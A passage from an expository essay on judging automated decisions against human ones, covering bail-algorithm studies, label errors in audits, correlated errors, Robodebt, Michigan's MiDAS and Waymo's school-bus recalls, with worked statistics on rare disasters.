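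The lenient judges' releases can also be used to test the algorithm using only recorded outcomes. In the imaginary court, suppose the judges who release 800 people in 1,000 have more lenient colleagues who hear similar cases and release 900, of whom 162 miss court. The test starts with those 900 and treats as jailed the 100 that the algorithm rates as riskiest. If 55 of those 100 had missed court, the remaining 800 would include 107 who missed it, compared with 120 of the 800 released by the stricter judges.

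In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 more defendants in every 100 and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If an algorithm had selected the same number of additional defendants to jail, in order of predicted risk, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 more in every 100. The second group of judges could have chosen all its additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

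This method assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing dangers that are not in the records. If they were better, some of the result would be due to their judgment rather than the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people released by lenient judges, then using it to predict the behavior of people released by stricter judges. The predictions matched what happened, so the lenient judges do not seem to have been better at noticing unrecorded dangers.

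The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. It would have cut missed court dates by 24.7% while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. Alternatively, it could have lowered the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% with the same number of missed dates. Because each comparison holds one total fixed, Kleinberg and colleagues don't have to say how many detentions are worth one missed court date. A similar exercise with felony defendants in 40 large American counties gave smaller gains, either an 18.8% cut in missed dates and new arrests or a 24.5% cut in detention.

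In the larger simulation, some people whom judges had jailed are released, so their outcomes are unknown. Kleinberg and colleagues filled these in with the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. They then tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates shrank to 58.3% of the original estimate and the reduction in detention to 44.2%, which still leaves about 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail. Much of the gain remains because it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are known.

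The simulation also assumes that judges would always follow the algorithm and that they should care only about whether defendants miss court. These assumptions are harder to defend.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 30% chance of missing court and jails someone without children whose chance is 25%. These decisions may be consistent if the judge was also considering what would happen to the child. The New York measure would still count the two defendants as wrongly ranked, and the algorithm would score better by leaving the child out of the calculation.

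Kleinberg and colleagues call this "omitted payoff bias" and tested two versions of it. The first is that judges might have been trying to prevent violence, whatever the law told them to consider. Choosing whom to jail by their risk of missing court would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The second is that judges might have been trying to limit racial disparities. Minority defendants would have made up 90.1% of those jailed under the algorithm, compared with 88.9% under the judges, but other versions of the algorithm lowered that share while still reducing missed court dates.

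These checks cover the most obvious alternatives but cannot cover aims that nobody recorded. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* notes that even a short stay in jail can make an innocent person lose a job, a home or access to medication. It makes this point about a paper by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which also measures only whether defendants return to court.

Researchers can still look for decisions that a judge's aims would not explain. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) defines a "systematic prediction mistake" as a release pattern that comes from misestimating the risk of some group of defendants, rather than from the judge's own preferences about who should face bail. These mistakes are hard to identify because judges don't reveal their preferences and may know things about a defendant that the records leave out.

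An invented case shows how a test can get around this. Suppose 45% of the young defendants a judge releases miss court. The judge also jails some older defendants, and the records of more lenient colleagues imply that at most 30% of them would have missed court. A judge who estimated risk accurately and treated everybody alike would set one limit and jail only people above it. The people jailed would then be riskier on average than the people released, whatever private information the judge used. Here the jailed older defendants were less risky than the released young ones, so either the judge's estimates are wrong or the judge is deliberately more lenient with the young.

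We can't tell from the data which of those two explanations is right. Somebody must first decide whether age is a legitimate reason for leniency. If it isn't, the pattern counts against the judge under either explanation.

### Judges who overrule a score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had an algorithm's advice. The judges received reports with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could overrule for any reason. They overruled it in 18% of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, including more than half of the cases in which the algorithm recommended detention.

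Angelova and colleagues compared each of the 62 judges with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate, so judges aren't penalized for overruling the score only because they prefer to release more people. About 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random when to overrule it. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

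The algorithm's side of this comparison is still an estimate, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated how often jailed defendants would have missed court by extending a trend across judges, who were assigned to cases almost at random. In the imaginary court, 15% of released defendants miss court when judges release 80% of the people they see, and 18% do when judges release 90%. A straight line through those figures gives 21% if judges released everybody, or 210 missed dates in 1,000 cases. The people released by the stricter judges account for 120 of those, so 90 of the 200 people those judges jailed would have missed court and 110 would have returned. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines separately for defendants below each score cutoff.

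The last stretch of the line is a guess, though that stretch is short when many judges release nearly everyone below the cutoff. Other ways of drawing the line gave similar results. But when Angelova and colleagues ignored the random assignment and assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

The 10% are evidence against removing discretion altogether. These judges overruled the score about as often as the others, and in similar cases, but they seem to have made better use of facts the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious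 violent crime while on release.

A court would have trouble acting on this because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show who belongs to the 10%. The better judges also resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Without a reliable way to identify the better judges, a court that cares only about misconduct would probably do better to restrict overrides for everyone, even though this would lose some good decisions.

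The two studies support the claim that an algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than most judges do, but they don't show that giving judges an algorithm will produce the gains in the New York simulation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommendations to be lenient made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. But following advice more often doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. These judges may have been more concerned with avoiding blame than with predicting risk, and avoiding blame would be another aim that the outcome doesn't measure.

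New York has since adopted its own pretrial release tool. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, the tool recommended release without bail in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023. A simulation based on data from a decade earlier, when the city jailed 26% of defendants, is a poor guide to what this tool achieves.

The problem also affects older studies that compared experts with formulas. Kleinberg and colleagues note that those studies largely ignored selective labels. A study of parole, for example, can only follow men whom a parole board has released.

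### Scoring a machine against human labels

In the mid-Atlantic city, a "new crime" meant a new arrest, which is a police officer's decision. Many systems' decisions can be checked only against another person's answer, not against an outcome. For example, a company that tests a content filter usually compares it with the decisions of human reviewers. The reviewers' answers count as correct by definition, so their mistakes distort the filter's score.

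Suppose a reviewer and a machine each label 1,000 posts as allowed or forbidden, and that someone knows the right answers:

| | Reviewer is right | Reviewer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | 930 | 40 |
| Machine is wrong | 20 | 10 |

The reviewer gets 50 posts wrong (5%) and the machine gets 30 wrong (3%). But a test that uses the reviewer's labels as the truth counts all 60 disagreements between them as machine errors, an error rate of 6%. The machine was right in 40 of those 60 cases. The test also misses the 10 posts that both got wrong, because the two answers match.

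If e_h is the reviewer's true error rate, e_m the machine's, and b the share of cases that both get wrong, then with two possible answers:

measured error rate = e_h + e_m − 2b

Here the machine's measured error rate is 5% + 3% − 2%, or 6%. A machine that made exactly the same mistakes as the reviewer would have a true error rate of 5% but a measured error rate of zero. No machine can beat the reviewer on this test, and a machine can improve its score by copying the reviewer's mistakes.

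The remedy is to have someone else examine the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the machine. In the example, that person would check 60 posts and find the machine wrong on 20 and the reviewer wrong on 40. The difference of 20 errors is correct because the posts on which they agree cancel out, just as the people whom both the judges and the machine would jail do. Both error rates would still be one percentage point too low, because they would leave out the 10 errors that the machine and the reviewer share. Finding those would require checking the 940 posts on which the two agree.

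In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited both a language model's labels and the employers' entries used as the benchmark for them. The model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and employers had filled in a field recording the same thing. The model labelled about 300 postings as remote that the employers had not, which counted as false positives. Farahat checked these against the text of the postings and found that 86% were remote jobs, so the model was right and the employers' field was wrong.

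The model missed 55% of the remote postings, but an audit that checked only the postings it flagged would have shown high accuracy. The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that the model caught. This was because the model tended to miss postings that mentioned remote work once in a long description, and better-paid jobs had longer descriptions.

Audits can introduce their own errors. Farahat found inconclusive evidence that a reader who could see the salary classified jobs differently from one who could not. An AI assistant read the audit records first, and Farahat then made or reconciled every final decision. If the assistant and the original model tended to misread the same postings, some of those errors could have remained.

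The instructions given to labellers matter too. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes asking people whether certain facts are present from asking them whether a rule has been broken. A reviewer may agree that a post contains an insult but think it doesn't break a rule against harassment, because it was a joke between friends. A filter trained on answers to the factual question may predict those answers very accurately and still remove posts the same reviewers would have allowed.

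## More decisions, and one fault repeated in all of them

Studies that compare people with machines normally give both the same cases and treat each case as separate. Both conditions often fail when an organisation automates its decisions. The organisation has a reason to make more decisions because each one costs almost nothing. A fault can also affect every case because the same program decides them all.

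### Cheaper decisions and extra cases

If the imaginary screening programme's error rate falls from 3% to 1% while it reads ten times as many scans, it makes 100,000 errors instead of 30,000. The number of errors rises whenever the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

That comparison leaves out the nine million people whose scans the doctors never had time to read. If 1% of them are also ill, 90,000 people have a disease that nobody looked for. Counting them as missed cases, and setting the machine to call back only the highest-risk group, gives these totals:

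| | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read 1,000,000 scans and nobody reads the other 9,000,000 | 27,000 | 93,000 | 120,000 |
| Machine reads all 10,000,000 scans | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

So the larger programme makes either three times as many errors or a sixth fewer, depending on whether leaving someone unscanned counts as a decision. In screening it probably should, because an undetected cancer harms the patient whether or not anyone chose to leave it alone.

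Debt collection is different because a benefits agency's investigation can only cost the person investigated money, rightly or wrongly, while the gain goes to taxpayers. Someone who is never investigated loses nothing. If expanding the system produces more wrongful demands, that increase is a real harm, and the people who receive those demands get nothing in return.

The extra cases also tend to be weaker than the ones staff chose for themselves. Imagine an agency whose staff investigate the 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, and that in 80% of them the agency really has overpaid somebody. Automation lets it add another 60,000 files, of which only 45% contain a real overpayment. Suppose that the agency demands money in every case, and that a wrongful demand does as much harm as a rightful one does good:

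| Files | Rightful demands | Wrongful demands | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| The extra 60,000 | 27,000 | 33,000 | −6,000 |
| All 80,000 | 43,000 | 37,000 | 6,000 |

The expanded programme still does more good than harm, so an agency that looked only at the bottom row would keep it. Stopping after the first 20,000 files would do twice as much good. The added cases therefore have to meet Mateos-Garcia's condition on their own, which is that the odds of being right must exceed the ratio of penalty to reward. In this example their odds are 27 to 33, which is too low.

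### The same average with a wider spread

Errors can also bunch together. Suppose a system makes N decisions, each with probability p of being wrong, and write ρ for the correlation between errors in any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that an error in one case gives no information about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is Np whatever ρ is, but the variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is:

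Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each of the N decisions contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each decision also forms a pair with N − 1 others, and every such pairing adds ρp(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of the total. For 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, it grows like this:

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
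| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

The formula multiplies ρ by nearly 10,000, so a correlation too weak to notice between two cases can still more than triple the spread.

The number of errors can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 means many periods with few or no errors and an occasional one with a great many. For example, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a month could make no errors in ten months out of eleven, then 1,100 in the eleventh because of a fault. The average is 100 errors a month and the correlation is about 0.1.

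If every error does the same harm, this system has the same expected loss as one that makes about 100 unrelated errors every month, but it is much harder to test. If the fault is equally likely to appear in any month, a six-month trial has a 56% chance of missing it and recording no errors. N decisions with correlation ρ provide roughly as much information as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, which for 10,000 decisions and a correlation of 0.1 is about ten. If all the cases went through one version of one program, an operator who reports a low error rate over a million cases may have much less evidence than that number suggests.

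Each error can also do more harm when errors are bunched together. An appeals office that can re-examine 150 cases a month will keep up with 100 errors, but it would need more than seven months to work through 1,100, and the people at the back of the queue would go without their money until then. (A separate problem is that one fault can do damage that no later saving makes up for.) But 1,100 similar complaints in one month are easier to trace to a common cause than 100 unrelated ones.

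### Many fallible people or one model

Human error is usually more scattered, which causes its own problems. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The price a customer paid therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

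Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split the average squared error of a set of judgements into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around it. They reject the idea that scattered errors cancel out, since overcharging one customer does not make up for undercharging another. A program that always gives the same file the same price removes the noise and leaves only the bias. If its bias is no worse than the staff's, the total error falls. This is a strong argument for consistency within one organisation.

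When people can apply to several organisations, they can be protected by the fact that those organisations make different mistakes. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 will be refused by all five. But if the banks all buy the same scoring model, they will all refuse the same 10%. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, yet far more people can't borrow anywhere when the banks share a model. Human lenders are never fully independent either. When loan officers across a city share a prejudice, applicants from the group they dislike may also be refused by all five banks.

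Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), show that shared reliance on one program can do harm even if the program never breaks down. In their model, two firms hire one after the other from the same applicants. Each can use its own recruiter or a ranking program that is more accurate than either recruiter, and each does better with the program whatever the other firm does. Yet at some levels of accuracy, the two firms together hire worse people when both use the program than when both use recruiters. With the program, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, so mistakes in the ranking can affect both firms, whereas a second recruiter would judge the remaining applicants independently. The problem disappears if the program is accurate enough.

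A firm may not avoid shared mistakes just by buying from a different supplier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different suppliers.

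Some of that agreement could come from errors in the answer key, which would make good models appear to make the same mistakes. But if any of the agreement is real, an organisation that uses a second model to check the first will catch fewer errors than the two models' separate error rates imply.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme sharply increased the number of cases and applied a faulty rule to a great many of them. It began with pilots in 2015, ran for about four years, and was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how the scheme came about, and the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

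By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had the fortnightly earnings that recipients had declared, and the tax office had the totals that employers had reported for the year. Software compared the two, and the department told people to go online and explain any discrepancy. If someone didn't reply, failed to explain the difference or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. If the average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment.

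A hypothetical student shows how this created debts from accurate records. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year. For the other 13 she has no work and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 in that fortnight. She declares all her income truthfully and owes nothing.

| | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Apparent overpayment each fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
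|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual earnings | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Her annual earnings, averaged | A$1,000 | A$450 | A$5,850 |

Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her debt to A$6,435. Her declarations and her employer's figure are both correct, so better data-matching would not help.

The rule worked well enough for people who earned the same amount all year, but it produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission points out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year doesn't coincide with the academic year. Errors were therefore highly correlated, and thousands of people with irregular work could receive the same wrong answer for the same reason.

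### Twenty thousand letters a week

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year its staff selected about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer reviewed each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. A discrepancy, like a camera alert in Roseville, was therefore a reason for somebody to look more closely.

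In September 2016, the department went from a limited release involving around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. These asked people to explain a discrepancy, and not all of them led to debts. At that pace, the department would contact about 52 times as many people in a year as staff had previously reviewed. It planned to work through 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. As the Royal Commission's overview explains, a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and the files that staff had already reviewed for those years had probably yielded most of the money. The additional cases were weaker, like the extra 60,000 in the imaginary agency, and now they got less scrutiny.

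The scheme also moved the burden of proof. Staff used to gather evidence before claiming that somebody owed money, but under Robodebt recipients had to show that they didn't. Some of the earnings in question were five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people online.

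Failing to respond also counted against the recipient. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, and the department could have expected that many of the others had moved house or stopped checking an old government account. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts that relied on averaging.

The 76% doesn't measure how many debts were false, because some of these people may have been overpaid. To find an overall error rate, somebody would have to recalculate each debt from actual fortnightly earnings. The government instead reduced to zero every debt that used averaging. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, gives an estimate of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of these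 people for almost A$752 million.

### Why the fault lasted

A fault that affects everyone with uneven earnings should be easier to find than one that appears in one month out of eleven. It would show up in almost any small sample if somebody checked the debts against payslips. The department ran pilots but launched the full online system without properly evaluating them.

It had also been warned. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. There was also separate policy advice that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

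By December 2016, newspapers were running many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry and decided in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and the other had misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

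The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it only in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that November, almost three years after the press reported the problem.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Much of the blame belongs to the people who designed and defended it. Staff who followed the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debts, but much more slowly. An officer who telephoned an employer would have learned when the person had worked, but the department removed that step to save money.

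The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. This might have been enough for Robodebt, since nobody needs to inspect complicated software to see what is wrong with spreading half a year's wages over a whole year. The commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. An auditor would still need honest answers from the department, which the Ombudsman didn't get in 2017.

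The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the averaging measure. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The settlements so far include:

- about A$112 million, which the government paid out in 2022 under a settlement from the previous year;
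- a further A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026 after lawyers appealed against the first settlement, using evidence from the Royal Commission;
- A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the new settlement.

About 125,000 people have registered claims on the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. These sums are on top of refunded and cancelled debts. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Money cannot make up for some of the harm. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

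### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake before Robodebt began. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with employers' records and looked for signs of fraud. One of its methods spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who lost a job mid-quarter could then appear to have collected wages and unemployment benefit at the same time.

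MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using once their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment.

The agency later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and by 2017 it had reported these results:

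| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 31,206 | about 13,700 | 44% |

These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all the unemployment claims MiDAS handled. A reversal may also mean only that the agency lacked evidence of fraud, not that the claimant was proven honest. But a fraud finding that carries a fourfold penalty should rest on evidence, and the agency could not support its finding in 93% of the automated cases.

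As the second row shows, the agency reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had some part. These findings held up better than the fully automated ones, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Human review can be a weak safeguard because staff who start with a computer's fraud flag and the same averaged earnings can easily repeat the computer's mistake. The reviews did not cover findings from before MiDAS, so we can't tell from them how much worse the system was than the people who did the work earlier. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

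### One repair for every copy

Defenders of automation reply, with good reason, that when a program misapplies a rule, an engineer can correct it once and improve every later decision. Correcting one official who misunderstands a rule does nothing for the others, and new staff will go on making the same mistake.

The number of errors from a shared fault is roughly:

errors = n × q × (t₁ + t₂)

Here n is the number of decisions a day, q is the share the fault makes wrong, t₁ is the number of days before the operator recognises the fault, and t₂ is the number of days until every copy has a working repair. Robodebt did so much damage because t₁ was years long. One instruction could have stopped the averaging at any time, but officials would not admit it was wrong.

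Waymo responded faster when one of its empty cars drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted its cars' operations in bad weather the same day, and that all 3,791 affected vehicles had an interim update by then. Retraining that many human drivers would take an employer more than a day.

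The interim update mostly kept cars away from the danger, which is quicker than enabling them to handle it. That may be enough for passengers, but it doesn't repair the fault. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. The remedy was still under development when Waymo announced that recall, according to NHTSA (2026).

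### The school-bus recall

A longer test of the reply began with Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. Waymo's cars also had an older feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the August release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

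The older feature had been harmless until the update, so these were new errors like those Yan and colleagues found when one version of a program replaced another. Software updates can spread a fault across a fleet as quickly as they can deliver a repair. This one reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect.

The first known incident was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, so the fault doesn't appear in its crash rates. By the time of the formal recall in December, the cars already had the new software, and none had to go back to a workshop.

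Eight weeks is fast by the standards of public administration, and it would have supported the case for centralised repair if the violations had stopped. Waymo's safety chief said the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. That can't explain later violations, including two in Austin in January 2026 and one on 25 March, which Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes.

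### A wrong answer from a person

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed one of the January incidents from video in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

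The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person the company employs to advise its cars. While it waited, a fourth car drove past. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash. The NTSB doesn't mention any connection between Waymo and the other five.

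The software sensibly stopped and requested help, and a person introduced the error. Correcting the software's predictions would not prevent that. Waymo would need to retrain its agents, show them a clearer picture, or program the car to stay put when its sensor data conflicts with the agent's response. An operator that fixes its code may still have to correct its staff individually.

The other drivers' conduct supports Waymo's view that people are poor at this too. It can't establish that Waymo's cars are better, because one video of five human drivers breaking the law doesn't show how many usually stop. It does show that human errors can happen in clusters. The three cars in the next lane may have followed one another past the bus, and the car behind the Waymo may have moved because the Waymo did.

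Waymo could also have limited the risk by keeping its cars off the road at certain times. The Austin school district had asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and the January incident happened within those hours.

### Did the repair work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the previous year's correction had been adequate. The regulator said it did so because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the correction, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

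That doesn't prove the repair failed, because the two periods are very different in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car received the correction, and almost a year passed between then and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the 36 or so school weeks that followed. Then 60% of the incidents came after the repair, even though the weekly rate fell by more than 60%, from 2.2 to 0.8. These numbers are invented because the press reports of the query give no total for either period. The real rate could have fallen by more or hardly at all.

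If the correction had removed the only cause, the incidents should have nearly stopped, so even a large fall would leave the later ones to explain. NHTSA wants to identify what caused them. One possibility is the wrong answer in January. Another is that the original diagnosis was incomplete, in which case every car in the fleet received the same incomplete repair.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and writes it up. Waymo's recall report linked 12 citations to the fault, while schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations in total. Some of the 25 may have had other causes,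 but a count of citations alone could easily miss incidents.

To settle the matter, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars met a stopped school bus and how often they drove past it, both before and after the correction. The same counts for human drivers would test the claim that the cars are now better than people. Austin's buses already carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district has part of the data on human drivers, but someone would still have to count the drivers who stopped.

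## Rare disasters that an average does not show

If one of the Waymo cars that drove past a stopped school bus had hit a group of children, the company's crash count would have gone up by one, the same as for a scraped bumper.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Imagine two systems that approve payments. System A gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and each mistake costs $100. System B makes $100 mistakes in only 0.5% of its decisions, but it also makes a $50 million mistake once in every 100,000 decisions, on average.

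| | Ordinary errors, per decision | Disasters, per decision | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% × $100 = $2.00 | none | $2.00 |
| System B | 0.5% × $100 = $0.50 | $50 million/100,000 = $500 | $500.50 |

B makes about a quarter as many errors as A, but its expected loss is 250 times as large, which the error rate does not show. The calculation is the same as for missed cancers and false alarms, except that the losses from individual errors differ by a factor of 500,000 instead of 20.

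B saves $1.50 a decision on ordinary errors, so it is cheaper overall only if its disasters cost less than $1.50 a decision on average. If each disaster costs $50 million, disasters would have to happen less than once in about 33 million decisions. Most trials are far too short to show whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in 33 million.

### Disasters missing from the record

If each decision independently has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of no disasters in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For system B and a trial of 100,000 decisions, that is about 37%. In a trial without a disaster, B's measured loss would be about 50 cents a decision, and the organisation would choose B over A. The analyst's arithmetic would be correct, but the average would omit the loss from disasters, which is the largest part of B's expected loss.

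A clean record does put a limit on how common disasters can be. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's probability is about 3/n. The true probability may be much lower, but if it were higher, a run of n trials would include at least one event more than 95% of the time.

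If system B makes 100,000 decisions without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 100,000, which would mean an average loss of $1,500 a decision. Showing that disasters are rarer than one in 33 million decisions would take about 100 million decisions without one, or more if errors are correlated.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. (The blog Driverless Future prefers to count fatal crashes, since one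 crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million.)

Injuries are so much more common than deaths that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Researchers can therefore say a good deal about Waymo's injury crashes but very little about deaths.

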